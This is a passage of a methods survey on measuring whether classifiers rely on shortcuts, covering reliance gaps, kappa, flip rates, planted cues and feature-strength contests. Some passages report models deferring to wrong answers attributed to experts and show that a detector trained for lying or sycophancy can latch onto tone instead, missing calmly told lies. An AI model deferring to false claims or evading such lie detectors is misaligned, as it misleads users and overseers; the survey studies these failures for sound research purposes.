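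Kappa needs large samples too. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% interval for error consistency was about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items and accuracies near 75%, and no higher than 90%. Many source splits fall outside the recommended accuracy range. Kappa is zero if only one of the two predictors is right on every item, and undefined if both are. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark that ranks 52 image models by how closely their errors match people's, they still found a difference between people and models, but the intervals for neighbouring models overlapped.

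Researchers usually compute an interval for the gap or for kappa with the bootstrap. They draw items from the split with replacement, recompute the figure, repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) warns that some methods produce intervals that are narrow but wrong. Treating related items as independent can produce such an interval, so if many articles come from the same publisher, researchers should draw whole publishers rather than single articles.

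### Shortcuts that don't name an answer

Follow rates require a shortcut that points to a particular answer, but some shortcuts only make a question easier. For example, a question-answering model that expects short answers will tend to miss long ones, but the expected length does not determine which words to copy from the passage. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) handles such cases by dividing the items into two segments.

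For each item, they compute a number that reflects the suspected shortcut, such as the length of the correct answer or the distance between the answer and the question's words. They split the items at a chosen threshold and bootstrap a confidence interval for the model's accuracy on each side. Their "prediction bias" is the lower end of the interval for the more accurate side minus the upper end of the interval for the other, or zero if the intervals overlap.

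Prediction bias is a deliberately cautious measure, but it depends on the size of the sample as well as the size of the effect. If the bootstrap draws as many items as each segment contains, model A's prediction bias rises from about 0.29 on the source split to 0.34 on the shifted one, only because the shifted split has more conflict items. Mikula and his co-authors avoid this by drawing 800 items each time, but that makes the result look too certain for a segment with far fewer items. The plain difference in accuracy, with an interval around it, is a clearer way to track a shortcut across splits.

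They also search for the threshold that makes the difference largest. This is reasonable when looking for a shortcut, but repeating the search on each split would change what the segments mean, so the researcher should fix the threshold on the source corpus. When they compared models trained on different datasets, they likewise kept the threshold that was best for the SQuAD model.

In their later study, Štefánik and colleagues instead used the relative drop, which divides the reliance gap by the accuracy on the items the shortcut can solve. Model A's accuracy falls from 98% to 58%, a relative drop of 41%. Because the relative drop depends on overall accuracy, it can rise when a model becomes less accurate on everything in the new data, even if its reliance gap stays the same. For example, a ten-point gap is a relative drop of 11% when accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and 22% when it falls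 from 45% to 35%.

Any of these differences can shrink because the model gets worse on the easy items. Mikula and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the segment where the model does worse. They note that some segments are harder for people too, so a gap of zero may be the wrong target.

Researchers should measure a model's reliance on a shortcut separately from its performance on new data. In one study, researchers retrained a model with a method that lowers its confidence on items a shortcut can solve. They targeted the habit of choosing answers close to the question's words. The model's F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, rose by an average of 2.8 points on three other datasets, but its prediction bias for that shortcut also rose by 1.1 points. Someone who looked only at the F1 scores would have concluded that the method had reduced the model's dependence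 on the shortcut.

### Using the model's scores instead of its answers

Sorting items into aligned and conflict discards information when the shortcut has many values, as text length does, or when the model gives a probability. A regression can use all of it. For each item $i$, let $m_i$ be the model's score for one label, such as the log-odds it assigns to "fake". Let $y_i$ be the correct label, $s_i$ the shortcut predictor's score, and $d_i$ equal 0 in the source split and 1 in the shifted split. The researcher fits

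$$m_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 y_i + \beta_2 s_i + \beta_3 d_i + \beta_4 s_i d_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures how much the model's score rises with the shortcut among source items that have the same label. In the shifted split, this slope is $\beta_2 + \beta_4$, so the interaction coefficient $\beta_4$ is the change in the model's dependence on the cue. Its confidence interval shows whether that change could be noise.

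If the model's answer, the label and the shortcut's answer are all coded as +1 or −1, $\beta_2$ in the constructed example equals the reliance gap, 0.40, and $\beta_4$ is zero.

The equation assumes that the model's score depends on the label equally strongly in both splits, which is often false. Suppose unfamiliar topics lower model A's accuracy by 13 points on both kinds of item, from 98% to 85% and from 58% to 45%. The reliance gap is still 0.40. But with splits of equal size, the regression estimates dependence on the cue at 0.55 in the source corpus and 0.39 in the shifted corpus, so it seems to have fallen. The shortcut is more closely tied to the label in the source corpus, so its coefficient there includes accuracy that came from other features. Adding a label-by-split term, $\beta_5 y_i d_i$, fixes this and should be standard.

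A regression on log-odds can also detect a cue that affects the model's confidence but not its answers, which the reliance gap misses. In Li's case with a perfect core cue, the trained classifier gave the shortcut a weight of 0.69 but made no errors on conflict items. Its reliance gap is zero, but $\beta_2$ would be 0.69. The gap is still the better measure of whether following the cue changes the model's answers.

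If the study covers many models and corpora, the items in the regression are no longer independent. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025), a study of how language models process grammar, handles a similar problem by adding random effects for the training and evaluation sets, which allow each set to have its own baseline.

### More than two possible answers

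With more than two classes, a model can get a conflict item wrong without following the shortcut. The follow rate and the accuracy on conflict items then no longer add up to 1, so the researcher has to report both. The reliance gap also no longer equals $a + c - 1$.

Experiments by Park and colleagues show how much this matters. For each of seven fixed ways of representing an image, most of them from trained networks, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the object from the representation. They varied how often the texture matched the object in the probe's training images. The last two columns are derived from their figures.

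| Texture matches object in training | Accuracy on conflict images | Follow rate on conflict images | Neither answer | Share of errors that follow the texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% | 38.2% | 11% |
| 25% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 34.9% | 22% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 30.9% | 37% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 25.8% | 53% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 3.1% | 97% |

In the first row, the probes are wrong on 43% of the conflict images, but hardly any of these errors come from the texture. Only 11% of the errors match the texture's class, which is the share expected by chance if errors fell evenly on the nine wrong classes. From the first row to the third, the follow rate almost quadruples, but accuracy reflects little of this change. It falls by only six points because many of the errors that the probes would have made anyway now go to the texture's class.

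The follow rate therefore needs a baseline. With $K$ classes and evenly spread errors, a model that ignores the shortcut gives the shortcut's answer on $(1-\text{accuracy})/(K-1)$ of the conflict items. When some wrong answers are more likely than others, a better baseline is how often the model gives that answer without the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava use such a control rate, but still treat a follow rate above it only as a reason to test the cue further.

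*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* shows why the control is needed. In this 2026 audit, prompts for multiple-choice questions attributed a wrong option to an expert, another AI or some other source. On questions the models had answered correctly without such a cue, Gemma followed the supposed expert 66% of the time, and Claude and Qwen did so 37% of the time. Claude followed the supposed AI only 1.3% of the time. The audit did not report how often the models switched to the same wrong option after irrelevant filler text, so the 1.3% could be ordinary switching. Such switching is unlikely to explain the much larger expert figures.

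The follow rate on aligned items also matters. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares cues that name the right option with cues that name a wrong one, on the same questions. The models get these questions wrong without a cue, and the wrong cues name options they would not have chosen anyway, so following either kind of cue means changing the answer. At every learning rate tested, the training reduced the follow rate for correct cues at least as much as for wrong ones. Reporting only the drop for wrong cues would have made the models seem better at telling good cues from bad.

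Error consistency also needs changing because it records only whether each answer is right, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score of 1. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a version called CAPA that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and can use the models' probabilities. CAPA equals error consistency when there are two classes and the models give only their top answers.

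The same approach works for agents, whose "answer" is an action. *When Listening Becomes Easier*, an October 2026 study of robot control systems, reports a "shortcut rate", which is the follow rate on scenes where the visual cue and the instruction point to different tasks. In one experiment, the robot had to pick up one of two bowls, and the researchers counted a shortcut if its gripper was closer to the wrong bowl when it first closed. One system, SmolVLA, never took the shortcut, with or without pretraining on actions, but only the pretrained version had some successes in all three test conditions. The version without this pretraining was not good at following instructions, despite its low shortcut rate.

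### Agreement between two full models answers a different question

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared full models with each other rather than with a shortcut predictor. It measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer on source data and on new data. On datasets where accuracy on new data was linearly related to accuracy on source data, agreement followed the same pattern, with almost the same slope and intercept. For one remake of the CIFAR-10 image collection, the slope was 0.84 for accuracy and 0.86 for agreement.

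Computing agreement requires no labels, so a researcher can fit the line using unlabelled new data, then estimate each model's accuracy on that data from its source accuracy. The average error of these estimates was at most two percentage points on datasets where the pattern held. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tumour images, neither accuracy nor agreement formed a clear line.

We can't tell from the estimate which cue the models share. Two classifiers that answer purely by house style agree on every article in both corpora, even if their accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, and so do two classifiers that judge every claim correctly.

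Shared errors can also make the estimate less accurate. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested groups of models that started from the same pretrained model. Models that differed only in the order of their training data, or in which part of it they saw, agreed too often on the new data, so their agreement no longer followed the same line as their accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average relative error of the estimates was 37% for models trained on the data in different orders and 15% for models whose last layers started from different random weights.

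## Ruling out other explanations for the change

A model's scores can change from one corpus to another even if it never followed the suspected shortcut. Three other explanations need separate checks: the new corpus may contain the labels in different proportions, its conflict items may be harder for any model, or the model may follow another feature that occurs together with the shortcut.

### A different class prior

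The class prior is the proportion of each label in a split. Suppose that in both corpora a classifier flags 95% of fake articles and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. The source corpus has 1,000 articles of each kind, and the shifted corpus has 1,000 fake articles and 9,000 real ones.

| | Source corpus | Shifted corpus | Shifted corpus, prior matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake articles flagged | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
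| Real articles flagged | 50 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | about 50 of 1,000 |
| Precision | 95% | 68% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Kappa with the correct labels | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Precision is the share of flagged articles that are fake, recall is the share of fake articles that the classifier flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Precision and F1 fall in the shifted corpus only because it has more real articles that the classifier can flag by mistake. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which precision falls from 0.889 to 0.008 as the positive class shrinks from half of the items to one in a thousand.

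The last column of the table shows the effect of prior-matched resampling. In the version that Verma uses, the researcher keeps all $F$ fake articles and draws

$$m = F\,\frac{1-\pi^*}{\pi^*}$$

real ones at random, where $\pi^*$ is the share of fake articles in the source corpus. The researcher then computes F1 and averages it over 20 such draws. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) gets the same result without discarding any articles, by multiplying the number of false positives by

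$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi^*)}{\pi^*(1-\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of fake articles in the new data. Here the factor is 1/9, which turns 450 false positives into 50. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) applies the same correction to F1.

F1 can also fall because the classifier's cut-off is wrong for the new data. The best-threshold score is the highest F1 that any cut-off could achieve on that data. If a stricter cut-off flagged 85% of the fake articles and 1% of the real ones, F1 in the shifted corpus would rise from 0.79 to 0.88, which would mean that part of the fall came from the cut-off. Finding the best cut-off requires labels from the new data, so this score is an upper limit on what a deployed classifier could achieve. The score still depends on the class prior.

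Average precision does not require a cut-off. The researcher ranks the articles by the model's score, calculates the share of fake articles from the top of the list down to each fake article, and averages these shares. The class prior affects this measure, although Verma describes it as immune. If four articles rank as fake, real, fake, real, the average precision is $(1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83$. Replacing each real article with nine that have the same score lowers it to $(1 + 2/11)/2 = 0.59$, even though a random fake article still outranks a random real one 75% of the time. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that the natural baseline for average precision is the share of positive items. Researchers should therefore compute average precision on prior-matched samples or report AUC, which the prior does not affect.

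Verma used these checks on news about unfamiliar topics and attributed most of the fall in F1 to the class prior and the cut-off. If a model's scores don't fully recover after matching, something else has changed, but not necessarily the shortcut. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested a model for skin conditions that Google had developed on cases from the United States. On cases from Colombia, the largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from about 1 to 13 percentage points.

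They then tested separately whether the patients, the conditions and the images had changed. For each test, they weighted the cases so that the two countries matched on the factors assumed to influence what was being tested. All three had changed. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions differed in frequency among patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed even for the same condition. Matching only the class prior would have left the changes in patients and images.

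### Conflict items that are harder anyway

A fake article in the style of a news agency may be fabricated carefully enough to mislead any classifier. A model that ignores style could then do worse on conflict items, so its reliance gap would not be evidence of a shortcut. To measure how much harder the conflict items are, a researcher can train a reference model with the same architecture on data where the cue is equally common in every class, so it doesn't help predict the label.

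Suppose the tested model scores 95% on aligned items and 70% on conflict items, while the reference model scores 90% and 82%. The tested model's gap is 25 points, but the reference model also has a gap of eight points. The remaining 17 points are a better estimate of what the tested model learned from the biased data. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that groups can differ in difficulty even when the training data are balanced, so the reference model's gap need not be zero.

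Balancing usually means discarding data, so both models should have equally large training sets. Otherwise, the reference model may be worse only because it was trained on fewer examples. For some cues, there is no balanced data. In the Reuters collection, for example, no publisher has both true and false articles, so a researcher could balance it by article length but not by house style.

OSCAR, a method from Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, uses a reference model to examine which parts of an image a classifier relies on. It compares three models: one trained on balanced data, the model under test, and one that predicts the suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex. The comparison has four steps:

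1. For each test image, compute an attribution map for each model, which estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the answer.
2. Divide the maps into regions and rank the regions by importance.
3. Take each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Correlate the tested model's ranking with the sex model's, after removing from both what the balanced model's ranking can explain.

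A high partial correlation means that the tested model concentrates on the same regions as the sex model, beyond what the task itself would explain. Achara and colleagues trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs in 10,000 chest X-rays, 9,950 of which followed an artificial association between the diagnosis and sex. The partial correlations were 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays, 0.85 to 0.97 for face photographs, where hair colour was associated with gender, and 0.89 for brain scans.

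When the researchers raised the share of training images that broke the association to 40%, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces. Accuracy in the worst group also rose, so the measure responds to the strength of the shortcut.

OSCAR compares regions rather than features, so two models can appear to agree when they use different features in the same place. The researchers' attempt to repair the models is a more direct test of whether OSCAR found the right regions. They reduced the weight of regions that the tested model shared with the sex or gender model and increased the weight of those it shared with the balanced model. For one network on the face photographs, accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75%, while shuffled versions of the same weights left it at 21% on average. On X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose by four points for one network and fell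 by one for the other. This evidence is strong for one of the face models and weak for the X-ray models.

The study also shows that finding a cue inside a model does not establish that the model relies on it. A probe trained on internal activations could recover the patient's sex from the balanced X-ray model almost as well as from the biased one (AUC 0.91 and 0.92 for the same architecture), yet the biased model had much lower accuracy in its worst group.

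### A third feature behind the agreement

A length rule and a model may agree because both depend on a third feature. If one publisher writes long articles with image credits, for example, a model that relies on image credits will often agree with the length rule. Comparing the model with a reference model trained on data balanced by length may not show which cue it uses, because balancing length can also change how common image credits are. The researcher needs to edit the suspected cue, keep everything else the same and see whether the model's answer changes.

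The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of items on which the edit changes the model's answer:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[M(x_i) \neq M(\tilde{x}_i)\right],$$

where $M(x_i)$ is the model's answer to the original item and $M(\tilde{x}_i)$ its answer to the edited one. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. *iFlip* (2026) uses this formula to judge edits that are *meant* to change the answer, so there a high rate is a success. In a test for shortcuts, the edit should leave the correct label unchanged, so a high rate suggests that the model depends on the cue.

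The flip rate ignores direction. If removing image credits makes some articles switch from "fake" to "real" and equally many switch from "real" to "fake", the edit has disturbed the model without showing that it treats image credits as a sign of fakery. The change in predicted probability has a sign:

$$\Delta p_i = p(y_k \mid \tilde{x}_i) - p(y_k \mid x_i),$$

where $y_k$ is the label the cue points to. If the model follows the cue, removing it should make the average change negative.

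This measure also detects changes too small to alter the answer. If the model's probability for "fake" drops from 95% to 85%, the flip rate doesn't change. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that measures based on each item's probabilities detected the effects of edits much better than the flip rate did. The flip rate is still useful for showing how often the cue decides the answer.

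### How edits go wrong

An edit can change the correct label, in which case the model is right to change its answer. It can also leave traces that affect the model, such as an awkward sentence or a visible seam in an image. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the 14.9% figure does not by itself show gender bias.

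They therefore recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words. For every item, the researcher subtracts the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of the edit, then tests whether the average difference is above zero. When Yang and colleagues applied this control to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about six. The method can still detect an effect, however, as it did for gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

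Researchers often use a language model to make the edits, and it may change the tone or grammar along with the cue. *RATE* (2024) checks for this by having the language model rewrite the text a second time to restore the original cue. If the tested model's scores don't return to their original values, the rewriting itself has affected them. The researcher can then compare the first rewrite with the second, since both have been rewritten but only the second has the original cue.

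An edit can also remove a cue's wording but leave its meaning. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK's check on film reviews, none of the 13 word patterns they tested had a significant effect. They expected this because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. But the edits had to keep each review's sentiment, so a review that lost the word "great" would still express praise in other words. The result therefore shows that the model did not depend on particular wordings, but not that it ignored sentiment words.

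Even a clean edit can flip a model's answer for a legitimate reason. *BELIEFSIM* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) asked language models whether a person from a given group, such as older or rural people, would believe a news claim. Swapping the group could change the answer because the groups' beliefs differ. The paper therefore also measured flips on claims that people from both groups had judged alike. Flips on these claims are better evidence of a shortcut, because the group doesn't help predict the answer.

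### Swapping parts of ships

*HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) edits photographs of ships to find out which parts a classifier uses. The type of a ship depends mostly on its superstructure, the part above the deck, but a classifier may also rely on the hull. The method divides each ship into six parts, three of the hull and three of the superstructure, and tests all $2^6 = 64$ combinations of original parts and replacements from another ship. A part's influence is the probability that swapping it changes whether the classifier names the right type.

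Every swap can leave a seam, so HullProbe repeats it with a part from another ship of the same type. This swap leaves similar traces but keeps the correct label, so its effect serves as a baseline:

$$\text{corrected influence} = \text{influence}_{\text{different type}} - \text{influence}_{\text{same type}}.$$

On a dataset with 26 types of ship, this correction reduced the average influence of a part from 0.18 to 0.06. About two-thirds of the apparent effect therefore came from image editing and from ordinary variation between ships of the same type. The hull accounted for 46% of the corrected total.

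This 46% does not measure how often the classifier followed the hull. When the researchers gave a ship the hull of a different type, the classifier still named the original type 73% of the time. It named the hull's type only 4.8% of the time and a third type in the remaining cases. Changing the hull often disrupted the classifier but rarely made it name the hull's type.

### Planted shortcuts and known nulls

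No one knows how much a classifier trained on ordinary photographs relies on the hull, so there is no true value to check the 46% against. To test the method, Mohammad and Younis planted shortcuts in the training images. In one experiment with two labels, the superstructure determined the correct label, and they tinted the hull red or blue so that its colour matched that label 90% of the time. They then trained some models normally and others with methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts.

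The table gives the flip rate when the researchers changed the planted cue in images the model had classified correctly. The last column is for the most effective of these methods, retraining only the last layer on balanced data.

| Planted cue | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Hull colour | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Background colour | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Hull grafted from another ship (three versions) | 0.52–0.59 | 0.09–0.15 |
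| Watermark too small to be learned | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The watermark is a known null, a cue that the model does not use. It is as important as the planted shortcuts because a measure that gives a high value for any altered image would detect all of them, but it would also give a high value for the watermark. HullProbe's flip rate for the watermark is 0.08, so a similarly low rate for a natural cue would be weak evidence of reliance.

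Planting the same cue at several strengths tests whether the measure can also distinguish strong reliance from weak. In photographs of cars, the flip rate under ordinary training was 0.82 with a strong colour shortcut, 0.30 with a medium one and 0.05 with a weak one.

Mohammad and Younis put more emphasis on a correlation of −0.94 between the flip rate and worst-group accuracy, across 45 models trained with grafted hulls. This evidence is less independent than it seems because both measures count errors on conflict items. Grafting the other hull onto an aligned item turns it into a conflict item, so a flip there is also an error. The null and the graded strengths are better evidence because the researchers controlled the cue's strength directly.

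The same approach works for text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted word-based shortcuts in partly synthetic data to test methods that highlight the words behind a classifier's answer. Some settings of these methods that earlier work had dismissed were better at finding the shortcuts. For a news classifier, a researcher could insert one invented phrase mostly into fake articles as the shortcut, and another equally often into both classes as the null. The researcher should also confirm on conflict items that the model has learned the planted phrase, because otherwise a low reading may be correct.

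Tests with planted cues show that a measure can detect a certain kind of cue at a certain strength, but not whether a natural cue is spurious. Mohammad and Younis, for example, leave open whether relying on the hull is a mistake, since the hull may help define some types of ship. A measure that finds an inserted phrase may still miss a more diffuse cue such as house style, so the planted cue should be as diffuse as the suspected one.

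### Minimum statistics

Researchers should train each model several times with different random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the training data. Mohammad and Younis used three seeds when they tested whether six training methods changed the hull's share of the influence. For five of the methods, the average change was at most 0.022, about as large as the variation between seeds. With only one seed, they could have mistaken this variation for an effect of the training method.

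Each result also needs a confidence interval, usually from the bootstrap. With few independent units, such as people or publishers, the interval will be wide. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, a model classifies 7 of 10 people correctly, and the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 35% to 93%.

When two models answer the same items, a paired test is more sensitive than comparing their separate confidence intervals. For accuracy, McNemar's test uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Verma's two best linear classifiers had 19 such articles out of 7,766, with one classifier right on 8 and the other on 11. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 65% of the time, so this result is no reason to prefer either. For changes in predicted probability, a paired t-test compares the predictions for each original item and its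 edited version.

A run with randomly shuffled labels checks the evaluation for errors. Shuffling leaves nothing to learn, so a score above chance points to an error such as test labels leaking into training. Verma's pipeline passed, with an AUC of 0.497. However, this check cannot detect a shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between the shortcut and the label.

Testing many cues produces false positives. UNMASK tested 172 patterns against three labels, or 516 pairs, and at the 5% level about 26 would look significant by chance if none had a real association. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0001. It is strict and can miss real cues. Ravuru and Srivastava used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the cues that pass. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest,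 finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and accepts the first $k$ cues, where $\alpha$ is the share of false positives the researcher will tolerate.

Researchers who find no effect should report the smallest effect their study could have detected. For the hull's share, this was about 0.04, so Mohammad and Younis can rule out larger reductions from the methods they tested, but not smaller ones.

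## Predicting which cue a model will follow before shifted data exist

Developers often have to decide whether to trust a classifier before they have shifted data to test it on. They can build training data in which two features always occur together, train a model on them, and then test it on made-up items that contain only one of the two features to see which one it learned.

If the two features predict the label equally well, something other than their accuracy must determine which one the model follows. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* introduced a distinction in 2023 between a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Li's threshold, under which a model follows the more predictive of two cues, does not account for availability.

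The researchers varied the prominence and predictiveness of features separately in synthetic data. Each item had a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$, and the sign of each indicated one of two labels. The researchers multiplied each value by a scaling factor before adding it to a 100-dimensional input, so a larger factor made a feature more prominent but no more informative. When both features indicated the correct label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the prominent one. If the shortcut was prominent enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. This preference was stronger in deeper networks.

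### Shortcut bias relative to an optimal classifier

Relying on a shortcut to some degree can be the best use of the training data. The paper therefore compares each model with an optimal classifier for the same data. It tests both on 900 items that evenly cover the combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$. With answers $\hat{y}_i$ coded as +1 or −1, the measure of reliance is

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right).$$

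It is 1 for a model that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core feature, and 0 for one that follows both equally. The shortcut bias is the difference:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

The optimal classifier can use a shortcut less than the shortcut's accuracy suggests. In these experiments, the random variation in the core feature and the shortcut had a correlation of 0.6. If the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight. If the shortcut's accuracy falls to about 78%, the optimal classifier ignores it because it adds no information beyond the core feature.

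A model can have a large reliance gap but no shortcut bias if the optimal classifier would have the same gap. The model may still fail on new data, because that classifier is optimal only while the shortcut stays as accurate as it was in training.

The paper also derives a rule for how availability and predictivity trade off. Under some approximations, a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a standard nonlinear unit) is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's availability and $\mu$ is a number that grows with its predictivity. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and a shortcut that is right 75% of the time has $\mu = 0.67$, so the network is more sensitive to the shortcut if the shortcut is more than 1.9 times as available. The rule predicts which feature the network prefers but gives little information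 about how strong the preference is.

Results were similar for photographs. The researchers trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images with a contradictory background fell much more than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background or turning the background grey raised accuracy on those images. Developers could therefore reduce a model's reliance on a cue by making the cue less prominent, even if they can't break its correlation with the label.

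### Training on features that always occur together

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on data in which several features always varied together. With colour and shape, for example, each colour came with its own shape. They then tested the networks on mismatched combinations, such as a shape in another shape's colour, to see which feature the networks had learned. Three architectures all followed colour rather than size, shape or orientation.

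On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of the three alone accounted for their perfect score on the diagonal. Scimeca and colleagues suspected a further cue that they had not labelled. A simpler possibility is that the networks took a majority vote of the three features. Such a network would get every diagonal item right but agree with each feature on only 75% of all combinations.

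In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied the design to text. They paired four grammatical features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the". They first checked that each model could learn each feature on its own, because the test shows a preference only if the model can detect both features. They also built the test sentences from different templates, so a model could not succeed by recognising a template.

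Most of the models tested could detect the grammatical features but followed the surface ones. Only the standard version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words, regularly followed the grammatical features instead. Availability therefore depends on the model as well as the feature, and a ranking of cues measured on one model may not hold for another.

It may be possible to predict which cue a model will follow even before training it. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when two features were equally predictive, models favoured the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network.

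### One strength per feature

A 2026 study ran such contests on a much larger scale to test whether a single number per feature could predict the winners. It used 37 two-valued text features, including language (Spanish or English), format (code or prose), tone (emotional or neutral), and the truth of claims (true or false). Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 could be built. The study trained models on each pair in both directions, for example on Spanish code against English prose and then English code against Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

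One language model wrote the passages and another checked that each had the intended features. Both classes drew on the same topics, so a classifier could not use topic to predict the label. The study then trained two main kinds of classifier. The first was Qwen3-1.7B, with all its weights fine-tuned so that it answered with one of two letters. The second was a linear probe on the unmodified model's activations, averaged over the passage.

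After training on Spanish code and English prose, the off-diagonal items are Spanish prose and English code. In each of these two groups, the study computed the average log-odds that the classifier gave to the answer indicated by language over the answer indicated by code. The score for features $A$ and $B$ is the mean of the two groups:

$$d(A,B) = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{2} \approx s_A - s_B.$$

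A positive score means that $A$ won. Averaging the groups also cancels any general preference for one letter, since that preference favours $A$ in one group and $B$ in the other. The feature strengths $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the values that best fit all the scores. They work like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result.

As an invented example, suppose language has a strength of 8, code 3 and emotional tone 1. The predicted score for language against code is 5 nats (units of natural log-odds), or odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of the answer that language indicates. For code against tone, the score is 2 nats, or about 7 to 1.

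To test the strengths, the study left out one pair at a time, refitted them on the rest and predicted the missing result.

| | Fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained in held-out pairs ($R^2$) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winners predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Triplets in which A beats B, B beats C and A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Rank correlation with results on four other models | 0.82–0.92 | 0.98–0.99 |

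This is strong evidence that, within the experiment, the outcome depends mostly on each feature separately rather than on the pairing. Passage length, topic and paragraph layout predicted which feature the model would follow about as well as chance, so they don't explain the result. But the study had already tested the features in the held-out pairs in dozens of other pairs. A cue outside the list, such as a news agency's house style, would have to be tested against some of the 37 features before its results could be predicted.

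For the probe, a short calculation explains why one number is enough. Suppose feature $A$ shifts the average activation by a vector $\mathbf{a}$ or $-\mathbf{a}$, depending on its value, and feature $B$ shifts it by $\mathbf{b}$ or $-\mathbf{b}$. The two training classes then lie at $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ and $-\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}$ around a common centre. A strongly regularised probe points roughly along the line between them, so its score for an off-diagonal item at $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}$ is proportional to

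$$(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}) = \|\mathbf{a}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{b}\|^2.$$

The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further, and the squared length of that movement measures the feature's strength. In the experiments, the size of the movement closely tracked the probe's strengths.

It tracked the fine-tuning strengths much less well. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63, and they differed most for planted strings and safety-related features. A developer who measures strengths with a probe therefore can't assume they hold for a fine-tuned classifier.

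### Lying and sycophancy are weak features

Language and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A detector trained for one of these behaviours on data with an accidental correlation is therefore likely to detect something else.

In one contest, the training data paired lies with emotional language and true statements with a neutral tone. The fine-tuned model then read a neutral passage in which every sentence was false. It labeled the passage "neutral" with odds of about 270 to 1, so as a lie detector it would have missed lies told calmly.

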